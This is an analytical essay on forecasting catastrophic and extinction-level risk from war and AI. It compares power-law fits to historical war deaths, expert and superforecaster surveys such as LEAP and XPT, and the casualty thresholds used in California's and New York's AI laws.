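Grilo responded by putting more weight on power laws fitted to successively smaller groups of the worst years. A fit to the worst 48% of years gave a risk similar to Clare's. A fit to years in which war killed at least 0.1% of humanity gave about 0.001% a year, and a fit to the worst 32 years gave 8.98 × 10^−12. Grilo concluded that the true tail falls off quickly and that the risk is astronomically low.

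Those 32 years may consist almost entirely of the Thirty Years' War, which covered 31 calendar years and includes the worst years after Grilo's correction for missing deaths. Our World in Data spreads each war's deaths evenly over its duration, which would give those years similar death rates. A group of similar values at the top of a dataset looks like a tail that suddenly drops off, even if the real deaths varied greatly from year to year. The very low estimate could therefore result largely from how the data were prepared.

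Clauset and Grilo had already disagreed about this kind of drop. Clauset pointed out that chance affects the largest events most, so even data from a true power law often seem to fall away at the end. Grilo accepted this but replied that the drop is still some evidence, and that deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the tail must eventually bend.

The tail must eventually fall faster because a war cannot kill more people than are alive, but this limit does not determine where that starts. Cirillo and Taleb's method accounts for the limit by stretching the scale of death tolls, which raises the toll of a war that kills 10% of humanity by only about 5%. The limit therefore does not explain why the tail in Grilo's later analysis starts to fall much faster at around 0.1% of humanity. Something else would have to stop wars from growing, such as the political pressure that Cioffi-Revilla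 and Midlarsky proposed.

### Wars or years

Clare doubted that Grilo should have counted deaths per year instead of per war. This kind of model treats each observation as an independent draw, and whole wars are closer to independent than years are, because a year in the middle of a world war is very likely to follow another year with many deaths.

Grilo replied that yearly deaths are the better measure of extinction risk. A war that killed 8 billion people over a century would not end humanity, because people would keep having children. World population grew by about 2% during World War I and 5% during World War II. Grilo also pointed out that the power law gave almost the same risk with either measure.

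Grilo is right about what extinction requires, but the annual data contain less evidence than the number of years suggests, as Clare argues. The two world wars cover twelve calendar years, which could account for more than half of the roughly 20 data points. If so, the curve depends mostly on two wars. The agreement between the power laws doesn't remove this problem, because Grilo's preferred estimate depends on the other curves.

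One solution would be to model the deaths in the worst year or two of each war. That would keep each war as a single observation while measuring how quickly it killed people. It would require reliable yearly death tolls, which exist for few early wars.

Clauset warned Grilo that it is questionable to assume that wars come from an unchanging process over very long periods, and described calculations like these as fun but not science. Grilo answered that estimating a yearly risk for the near future does not require the process to stay the same for thousands of years. That is true, but the estimate still depends on extending the curve from 0.15% of humanity to 50%, a factor of more than 300, and on the years since 1816 being representative of the present.

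### Combining models that disagree

Most of the gap between Clare's and Grilo's estimates comes from how Grilo combined the curves. The 100 best curves gave a median annual probability of extinction of 6.36 × 10^−14, but their arithmetic mean was 0.132%, about 20 billion times the median and ten times Clare's estimate. If that mean were right, the chance of extinction over 77 years would be about 10%.

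A commenter argued for using something close to the mean of the models' estimates. Suppose two models are equally likely to be true, and one gives a 1% chance of extinction while the other gives zero. The overall chance is 0.5%, and it stays close to that if the second model gives one in a trillion instead of zero. When several models fit equally well, most of the risk comes from the possibility that one of those giving a higher chance of extinction is correct.

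Grilo agreed in theory, since the models are mutually incompatible, but thought the mean gave far too much weight to outliers. For example, the 33 best-fitting curves had a mean estimate of around 10^−13, but adding the 34th, which gave 0.0219%, raised the mean to more than 6 in a million. Grilo also noted that medians have performed better than means for combining forecasts on Metaculus.

The commenter's rule, which weights each curve's estimate by the probability that the curve is true, is better than Grilo's median. A median can cancel out the errors of Metaculus forecasters because they are all estimating the same thing, but competing curves are different accounts of how wars behave. Grilo's median also depends on which curves are in the software library. Adding fifty more curves with thin tails would lower it, even without any new evidence about war.

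The simple mean has the same weakness, because it treats every curve as equally likely. Some curves should get almost no weight, because at an extinction risk of 15.7% a year humanity would almost certainly not have survived the 199 years in the data. Survival alone is imperfect evidence against them, since nobody would be here to analyse the data if humanity had died out. But a curve with such a high extinction risk should usually also predict wars that kill a tenth or a half of humanity, and no war since 1816 has killed that many.

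The answer therefore depends on how much weight each curve gets, which nobody has estimated. If forecasters gave the power law a 10% chance of being right and treated the risk under every other curve as zero, they would get a risk of about 0.001% a year, a tenth of Clare's figure. To reach Grilo's 6.36 × 10^−14, they would have to give the power law less than one chance in a billion of being right, which twenty data points cannot justify.

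Clare reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Clare accepted that the original estimate was probably too high, but found odds of 1 in 16 trillion implausible for a world with more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Grilo said, fairly, that intuition is a poor guide to such small numbers, but acknowledged that the estimate could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### What the data support beyond World War II

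The estimates in the table diverge quickly as the size of the war increases. The first three columns use Clauset's power law with the best estimate of α and values one standard error (0.07) either side. The last column uses a lognormal distribution with the same median and mean as COW's 95 wars (8,000 and 334,000 battle deaths). The lognormal is a rough illustration rather than a careful fit. Each figure is the chance of at least one such war in 77 years, assuming a new war every 1.91 years.

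| Battle deaths | α = 1.46 | α = 1.53 | α = 1.60 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million (World War II) | 46% | 30% | 19% | 10% |
| 33 million | 36% | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 billion | 9% | 4% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 8 billion | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.0009% |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about five at the size of World War II and eight at twice that size. These ranges are narrow enough for a forecaster to use, and they support taking seriously the chance of a war somewhat larger than any on record. But the best power-law estimate is about 100 times the lognormal one at a billion deaths, and about 1,500 times at 8 billion. COW's data cannot show which estimate is more accurate, because the two curves differ most at sizes no recorded war has reached.

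For wars more than about twice the size of World War II, forecasters should therefore stop relying on a fitted curve and separately estimate the chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity and the chance that such a war goes on to kill everyone. Extending Steinhardt's rule to wars alone gave about 0.04% a year for the first, which was already little more than a guess.

A power law implies a value for the second part, the probability that a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity kills everyone, though its users rarely state it. With an α of 1.53, this probability is 30%. Multiplying it by the 0.04% annual chance of such a war gives an extinction risk of 0.012% a year, almost exactly Clare's figure. Grilo calculated that this probability had to be at least 14.8% for any of the fitted curves to match Clare's risk. Grilo considered that far too high, while Clare thought it high but not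 absurd.

Metaculus forecasters gave lower figures for a related question. They estimated that a nuclear catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity would have a 5% chance of killing 95%, and that a biological catastrophe of that size would have a 10% chance. Using 5% instead of 30% lowers the yearly risk to 0.002%, or about 0.15% over 77 years. Even that may be too high for extinction, since killing 95% of humanity would leave about 400 million survivors.

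Evidence about the second part has to come from sources other than the war record, such as research on nuclear winter, engineered diseases and how well isolated groups could survive. The second part also depends on whether the weapons of a future war, including any that use AI, resemble those of past wars. The war record provides very little evidence either way about wars hundreds of times deadlier than World War II, so ordinary evidence about weapons and survival should be enough to change the estimate substantially. Grilo instead claims that only "extraordinary evidence" could justify a much higher risk for an AI, biological or nuclear war, which treats the war record as a strong argument against extinction.

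## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe and the thresholds they use

When the war record hardly covers a kind of harm, forecasters often ask experts for its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute did so from May 19 to June 10, 2026, in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The panel also forecast a much larger event, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of that by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

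A small war can kill 50 people in a day, while 10% of humanity is about 830 million. Other surveys and laws set thresholds between these numbers, and most of those thresholds have no direct counterpart in the historical data.

### Who is on the panel

*Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's launch post, lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the Institute reweights to represent the United States. The same panel answers new questions every month, so the Institute can later check who was right.

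The Institute chose these people for their knowledge of AI or their forecasting record, not for expertise in war or disasters. A staff member explained under the launch post that the Institute usually studies risks in separate projects, which lets it recruit experts on each risk. Other waves have covered security and geopolitics, robotics and the economy.

### What makes an event AI-driven

Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Both experts and superforecasters thought that, if the event happens, there is a 25% chance it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance it will come by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives overall probabilities of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians may not match what any single expert believes.

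A constant risk of about 4% a year gives nearly the same timing:

By the end of 2050: 1 − exp(−0.04 × 24.5) = 62%

By the end of 2035: 1 − exp(−0.04 × 9.5) = 32%

Together, the answers imply a roughly steady risk, even though many panelists expect AI to become far more capable over those years.

In war data, 50 deaths is a very low threshold. UCDP recorded 65 conflicts in 2025 that each had at least 25 battle deaths. Deciding whether AI caused the deaths is harder than deciding whether an event meets the threshold. If an AI system selects the target of an air strike that kills 60 people, people might disagree about whether to call the deaths AI-driven or attribute them to the commander who approved the strike.

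War is also only one of the causes the panel considered. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. A historical rate of war is therefore relevant to only part of the 62%.

The $100 billion alternative is also ambiguous, because losses can build up across many small incidents. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects $70 billion in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. Losses could soon approach the threshold if a year of AI-assisted fraud counts as a single event, but not if each fraud counts separately. COW faces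 a similar choice when it decides whether a long conflict with lulls is one war or several.

### A tenth of humanity within five years

For the larger event, the Institute asked the panel to consider different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe.

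| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference by 2030 is more than twelvefold. In the rapid scenario, the forecasts imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. The rate until 2050 is the same as Steinhardt's historical rate for disasters of that size from all causes.

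Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to lead governments to require protections first. On that view, an event with 50 deaths could make a much larger one less likely, so forecasters cannot simply extrapolate from one threshold to the other.

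The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. With rapid AI progress, the median expert gave 15%, compared with 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. The Institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each person, and the median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Since the AI-related risk in the slow scenario was 2%, that share implies a total of roughly 7%. Both scenarios then leave about 5% for all other causes, which suggests that the experts thought rapid AI progress would add a new danger more than it would change existing ones.

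It is unclear which catastrophes belong in that remaining 5%. The Institute's post describes the AI question as covering a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" in one place and an "AI-related" one in others. Suppose two nuclear powers go to war after an AI warning system falsely reports an attack. The war is clearly AI-related, but a forecaster might say that the leaders who ordered the launch directly caused it. Panel members who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Those who gave it a smaller share treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial in their own right. Some of their disagreement may therefore be about how to classify the same possible catastrophes.

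Each of these figures assumes a particular speed of progress, so none is an overall forecast. In the launch post, the average expert gave 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. If these percentages can be used to weight the scenarios, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 would be between about 4% and 8%, depending on the risk in the moderate scenario.

But the 23% is a forecast of the share of panel members who would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, not the probability of that scenario. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose it, and that another scenario would get more votes, would still have answered 23%. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the confusion between the two, and the Institute corrected its wording. Calculating an overall figure still requires a probability for rapid progress.

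### How well the panel has done so far

The experts have underestimated AI progress on some early questions. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that this meant solving only five of fifteen problems, a very small sample, but the result still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

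AI progress was also outpacing a later forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluator METR had already measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

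These misses are a good reason to give the rapid scenario more weight than the panel would have. They do not show that the panel underestimates the danger within that scenario, because a forecaster can misjudge AI's capabilities and still be right about how often AI will kill people.

Medians also don't show what forecasters think an event would mean. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives an example from an earlier wave. The Institute's blog post reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark by 2028. The full report added that many respondents thought this would prove little, partly because so many of the benchmark's questions are about weather, sport and finance. Similarly, someone could be confident that AI will cause an accident with 50 deaths without thinking that this makes a far larger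 disaster likely.

### A hundred thousand deaths

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* uses a threshold of 100,000 deaths, which falls between the panel's two. Its researchers asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic that kills that many people. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could make such an epidemic more likely by helping people with laboratory work.

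The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if LLMs gained several hypothetical abilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Over ten years, the two rates give:

1 − (1 − 0.003)^10 = 3%

1 − (1 − 0.015)^10 = 14%

The median respondent did not expect LLMs to match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers tested them and found that they already had. If that ability is enough to justify the higher figure, the specialists' answers imply a current risk of about 1.5% a year. The specialists lowered this to 0.4% a year, or about 4% over ten years, assuming that developers add safeguards to their models and that companies selling synthetic DNA must screen orders.

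This question includes epidemics in which AI plays no part, unlike the panel's AI questions, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is a better measure of the danger AI adds than the 1.5% alone.

Wars have killed this many people far more often. In the Project Mars data, wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers occurred about once every 15 years, or nearly 7% a year. That is more than four times the raised epidemic risk and over twenty times the original. A forecaster who used the war rate for "an event that kills 100,000 people" would greatly overestimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic.

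### A million deaths in one year

Samotsvety's 2024 summary table puts the probability of more than a million direct deaths in any one of the next ten years at 23% for war, 12% for a third world war and 10% for AI. The forecasters tied only the 23% for war to a historical rate for the event itself.

Besides the 18% a decade from the two world wars, they cited a rate based on data from 1400 to 2000. It gives a 21.5% chance that at least one of the ten years following a quieter year would have a death rate that high. Because this method counts moves from quiet years into violent ones, a long war adds only one case. The data are probably Brecke's, given the dates. If so, they include deaths from hunger and disease, while Samotsvety's question covered only direct deaths.

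The two rates are close partly by coincidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One is based on two famous wars, and the other on six centuries of data, with deaths measured as a share of world population and all the conflicts in a year added together.

Samotsvety combined its members' forecasts by converting them to odds and taking the geometric mean. For n forecasts:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

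The five forecasts listed for war (20%, 20%, 40%, 25% and 21.5%) combine to 25%, the figure in the discussion. The table's range starts at 18%, lower than any of the five. Adding a sixth forecast of 18% gives 23%, which probably explains the table's lower figure. The same explanation works for a third world war, where the four listed forecasts combine to 15% and adding the table's minimum of 5% gives 12%.

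For war, the geometric mean of the odds and the simple average of the five forecasts both give about 25%. For AI, the forecasts were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.7%, while the simple average is 17%, because the geometric mean gives more influence to the two forecasters who thought the event very unlikely. War therefore looks more than twice as dangerous as AI using the geometric mean, but only about one and a half times as dangerous using the simple average.

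### Counting an AI-driven war twice

Under Samotsvety's rules, a war fought with AI can count under both war and AI. The chance that at least one of the two events happens is:

P(war or AI) = P(war) + P(AI) − P(both)

Here "both" means futures that count under both headings. The total would be 23% if every AI disaster on this scale were also a war, 28% if half the AI risk came through war, and 33% if none of it did.

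The overlap can be much larger for one person. One forecaster put 40% on superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrives, and 20% if it doesn't:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%

This figure includes AI-powered wars. The same forecaster apparently also gave the 39% for war described earlier. Adding the two gives 79%, but the combined probability could be as low as 40% if they cover mostly the same futures.

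A forecaster who starts from a base rate can easily count the added risk of AI-driven war twice. For example, they might start with 18% for war, raise it to 25% because AI could make wars more likely, and then add a separate estimate for AI catastrophe that also includes AI-driven wars. One remedy is to forecast three events that cannot overlap: a war in which AI plays no material part, an AI-enabled war, and an AI disaster outside war. The historical rate is most relevant to the first.

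The same problem affects *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary of MIT's survey of 272 AI experts. Assuming business as usual, the experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18). But weapons, cyberattacks and competition between developers could all contribute to a single disaster, so the combined chance could be only slightly above 10%.

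A comparison with LEAP suggests that the MIT survey's 18 risks cover many of the same events. The MIT survey's threshold was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A single event that met either of the first two criteria would also meet LEAP's threshold, which is easier to reach, yet LEAP's experts gave such an event only about a 16% chance by 2031. If the 18 risks don't overlap heavily, either the two groups disagree greatly or much of the MIT figure comes from intangible harm that LEAP left out.

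Even if the dangers on a list didn't overlap, their ranking would apply to only one threshold. A reader of *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, the forum version of Samotsvety's exercise, noted that some of the dangers it lists are much more likely than others to kill over 100 million people.

### The 2022 tournament

LEAP's definition of catastrophe, with its threshold of 10% within five years, comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade each other. The XPT defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

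Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, gave the main results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 9%. For extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. Karger later attributes the extinction figures to AI, but they cover all causes. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, gives 3% and 0.4% for extinction caused by AI.

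The experts' probability of catastrophe was thus about twice the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction was six times as high. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely a catastrophe on this scale is to end in extinction. Dividing each group's extinction probability by its catastrophe probability gives 30% for experts and 11% for superforecasters. The experts' 30% matches what Clauset's power law implies for war, while the superforecasters' 11% is close to the 5% to 10% that Metaculus gave for nuclear and biological catastrophes killing 95% of humanity.

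Astral Codex Ten argues that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where they had a clear historical record and disagreed most about events that had never happened. For natural pandemics, the historical record implied about a 20% chance by 2100. Experts gave 8% and superforecasters 4%, both well below the historical figure, presumably to allow for better medicine. Their forecasts differed by a factor of two, compared with roughly eight for AI extinction.

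There may be no historical cases that meet the tournament's own definition of catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades rather than five years. The Black Death arguably qualifies, though, because Steinhardt's list says it killed 27% of humanity between 1346 and 1353, which would be 17% in five years even if the deaths were spread evenly over the eight years. The Plague of Justinian would reach only 8% on the same assumption, though its worst five years could have been deadlier. No recorded war comes close, since World War II killed about 3%.

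An absence of cases does not make the risk zero. Samotsvety's solar-storm estimates use Laplace's rule of succession, which can give a rate even for an event that has never happened:

yearly chance = (past events + 1) ÷ (years observed + 2)

The rule gives a 0.19% chance of such a war each year, or about 13% by 2100, if it is based on the 525 years since 1500, which had none. If it is based on 2,000 years with none, it gives 0.05% a year, or less than 4% by 2100. Nearly all of the difference comes from the choice of starting date, so a forecaster can learn little about war from either figure.

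Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion moved neither side of the disagreement much, despite incentives to share the best arguments. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, complained that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, and said he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

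*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on those questions and their views of long-term risk. Short-term accuracy therefore does not clearly show whose forecasts to trust on whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

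A smaller follow-up project brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI risk. Rodriguez and Harris report that the concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, while the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The estimates were 40% and 30% for the next 1,000 years, using a broader definition that included the loss of half the population. The gap narrowed mainly because the sceptics expected the danger to come later.

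In that project, war was a possible sign of danger from AI. The concerned group said its estimate would change considerably depending on whether two major powers officially declared war by 2030 and fought for at least a year. Karger suggested that such a war could speed up investment in AI. This definition of war is much narrower than any database's. The United States never declared war in Korea, so the years of fighting between American and Chinese troops there would not have counted.

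### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have set lower thresholds than most forecasters, but for a narrower set of events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

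The act's financial threshold is a hundredth of LEAP's. Its casualty threshold is also lower, because it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. If three people were seriously injured for each one killed, about 13 deaths would be enough to meet it.

However, the definition also requires that the model give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It would usually exclude an infrastructure failure caused by an ordinary AI error, which was one of the outcomes LEAP's forecasters most expected.

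The California act's definition of catastrophic risk would also exclude much military use of AI. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which excludes smaller, specialised systems for guiding drones or choosing targets. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A war in which the American military lawfully used AI to kill thousands of people could therefore count as an AI-enabled conflict but not as a catastrophic risk under the act.

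New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through such weapons or through conduct by an AI model that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

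LEAP's 62% therefore does not estimate the chance of a catastrophe as either law defines it. The laws' lower thresholds would raise the probability, but counting only the causes they list would reduce it, and the survey does not separate the two effects.

### The definitions side by side

The table lists thresholds roughly from smallest to largest. It also includes two that the forecasters or their colleagues have used elsewhere, one from a Metaculus question that a Samotsvety member cited and one from a survey on the chance of a large nuclear war, presented at Harvard's Belfer Center.

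| Source | Event | Forecast | Nearest historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, by listed routes | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, by listed routes | None | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 | None for AI; 65 conflicts had at least 25 battle deaths in 2025 |
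| Metaculus, cited in 2024 | AI causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | 25% by 2032 | None for AI; interstate wars with 1,000 battle deaths, 0.49 a year |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 0.3% a year, or 1.5% with stronger LLMs | No agreed rate; wars with over 100,000 soldiers killed, one every 15 years |
| Samotsvety, war | Over 1 million direct deaths in one year | 23% in ten years | 18% or 21.5% in ten years |
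| Samotsvety, AI | Over 1 million direct deaths in one year | 10% in ten years | None |
| *Prioritizing Risks from AI* | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | Over 10% in five years for each of 18 risks | None for AI |
| Belfer Center | Nuclear war with at least 10 million deaths by 2045 | Not compared here | None for nuclear war; both world wars killed more than 10 million |
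| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) by 2100 | None for AI or war; at most two epidemics in about 2,000 years |
| XPT, 2022 | Any cause kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 20% (experts) or 9% (superforecasters) by 2100 | At most two epidemics in about 2,000 years |
| XPT, 2022 | Human population falls below 5,000 | 6% (experts) or 1% (superforecasters) by 2100 | None |

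A stricter definition can get a higher probability when different people make the forecasts. The Metaculus question required twenty times as many deaths as LEAP's, or twice the damage, but its forecasters gave a 25% probability by 2032. Two years later, the LEAP experts' forecasts implied roughly 16% by 2031.

Five of the definitions set thresholds for both deaths and financial losses, and an event needs to meet only one of them. A cyberattack that did $100 billion in damage would meet LEAP's threshold even if nobody died. War databases record deaths but not financial losses, so their rates cannot serve as a starting estimate for such an event. An AI forecast would need to cover deaths alone to be comparable with the war record.

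## Whether AI-enabled harm fits the historical categories

Even if an AI forecast and a historical rate use the same death threshold, they are comparable only if the war record could include the kind of harm being forecast. A war fought with AI-guided drones clearly resembles past wars, but an AI system that kills people without any army involved may not resemble them at all. Forecasters disagree about when war is a useful reference class, and the war databases' rules would exclude some of the AI disasters that people worry about most.

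### The case for starting from war deaths

War is the main way people have deliberately killed each other on a large scale. In the discussion under *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo therefore called past war deaths "the most natural prior" (starting estimate) for future war deaths.

Grilo wants strong evidence before moving far from that estimate, partly because past weapons have not clearly raised war deaths as a share of population. Grilo compared the worst 15 years of each century since 1400. The death rate in those years rose from one century to the next three times and fell twice. Early records miss more deaths than later ones, so complete records would probably show even less of a rise.

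Grilo also argues that people usually get better at preventing damage as they get better at causing it. The area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since its peak in 1962. Military spending fell as a share of the world economy between 1960 and 2000 and has been fairly steady since.

The argument about past weapons is reasonable for thresholds set as a share of humanity, but weaker for fixed numbers of deaths. World population has grown more than tenfold since 1400, so a war that killed the same share of people today would kill more than ten times as many. The nuclear comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it starts from the most dangerous year. Both world wars dominate Grilo's data, but countries fought them almost entirely without nuclear weapons, so their death tolls cannot reflect what even a much smaller arsenal could do.

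### Whether new weapons change the range of possible wars

Stephen Clare accepts that wars might be roughly independent of each other, but doubts that they all come from the same distribution. Clare attributes the size of World War II partly to globalisation, machine guns and bombs, which had widened the range of possible wars. Armies fought it across three or four continents, which would have been impossible before the twentieth century, yet about a third of COW's data comes from wars before 1900. Clare thinks the range has widened again since 1945, so pooling all these wars understates the current risk.

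Grilo replied that larger wars might also be rarer. Globalisation expands trade, which may discourage war, and more destructive weapons may deter attacks, though Grilo was not fully convinced about deterrence. Clare suggested that nuclear weapons were the kind of strong evidence Grilo had asked for. Grilo partly agreed, but estimated only about a 3 in a million chance that the climatic effects of a nuclear war would kill half of humanity before 2050.

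Clare and Grilo can both be right, because Clare's point is mainly about how large wars can get and Grilo's about how often they happen. Grilo's claim that protection keeps pace with destruction is less certain. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who argue that the balance between attack and defence depends on how much each side invests, not on the technology alone. Defence against AI weapons could therefore fall behind if governments spend too little on it. In the paper's survey of 111 American national security practitioners, 59% named speed of response as one of the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, though the respondents were recruited through professional networks and may not represent the whole field.

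### Car crashes and asteroids

The parody about traffic and factory deaths shows how much the base rate depends on the choice of reference class. Grilo rejected the comparison because car accidents lack the features that could let AI cause human extinction.

War data may be less useful for estimating harm from an AI system acting on its own than harm from AI-enabled conflict. In an AI-enabled conflict, people still decide to fight, and they can negotiate or surrender when their losses mount. Those limits helped determine the size of every war in the record, but they might not apply when an AI system acts alone.

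Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, asked what Grilo's method would produce for asteroids. Asteroids have killed hardly anyone in the past 200 years, so a curve fitted to those deaths would give an extremely small chance of an impact that kills a billion people. Scientists have better evidence about this danger, such as data on past collisions. Greenblatt concluded that either the method produces bad starting estimates or forecasters should often move very far from them.

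Grilo answered that war data require less extrapolation than asteroid data. War killed about 0.3% of humanity in the worst year of Grilo's data, so extinction would be more than 300 times as large. For asteroids, it would be at least ten million times as large. Grilo also argued that an extremely low estimate would be correct for asteroids, because a 2022 study by Salotti put the yearly risk of extinction from asteroids and comets at about 2 in 100 trillion.

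The point about stretching is sound, but Salotti's figure is for extinction, while Greenblatt had asked about a billion deaths. An impact that killed a billion people and left billions alive could be far more likely than one that caused extinction. A method based on 200 years of deaths would miss that danger too.

The disagreement about AI is narrower than these exchanges suggest, because Grilo agreed that a yearly risk as tiny as the preferred estimate for war would not make sense for extinction caused by AI. But Grilo still holds that past wars and terrorist attacks give strong reason to think an AI war or an AI-assisted terrorist attack would not end humanity.

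### Species extinctions as a comparison

For an AI system acting alone, Grilo prefers the record of other species dying out, drawing on Jacob Steinhardt's review of extinctions. In normal times, about one species in a million disappears each year. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as humans spread around the world, about 34% of mammals died out, compared with the roughly 4% that the normal rate would predict. (Fossils usually reveal the loss of a genus, a group of related species, so these percentages are approximate.)

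The losses were worst among large mammals and in Australia and the Americas, where animals had no experience of humans, and mildest in Africa, where other mammals had evolved alongside humans. Steinhardt follows a review which concluded that humans set off the extinctions in many regions and that a changing climate affected their timing and severity.

New predators do not usually wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve if prey become too scarce. Humans could survive when prey became scarce because they could eat many different things and live almost anywhere. Steinhardt concluded that when another species causes an extinction, it is typically one that the victims have had no chance to adapt to and that can spread without them.

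Today's AI meets the first of those conditions better than the second. It is new, but it depends on people to make its chips and run its power stations. The comparison would become much more relevant if AI systems could maintain and copy themselves without human help.

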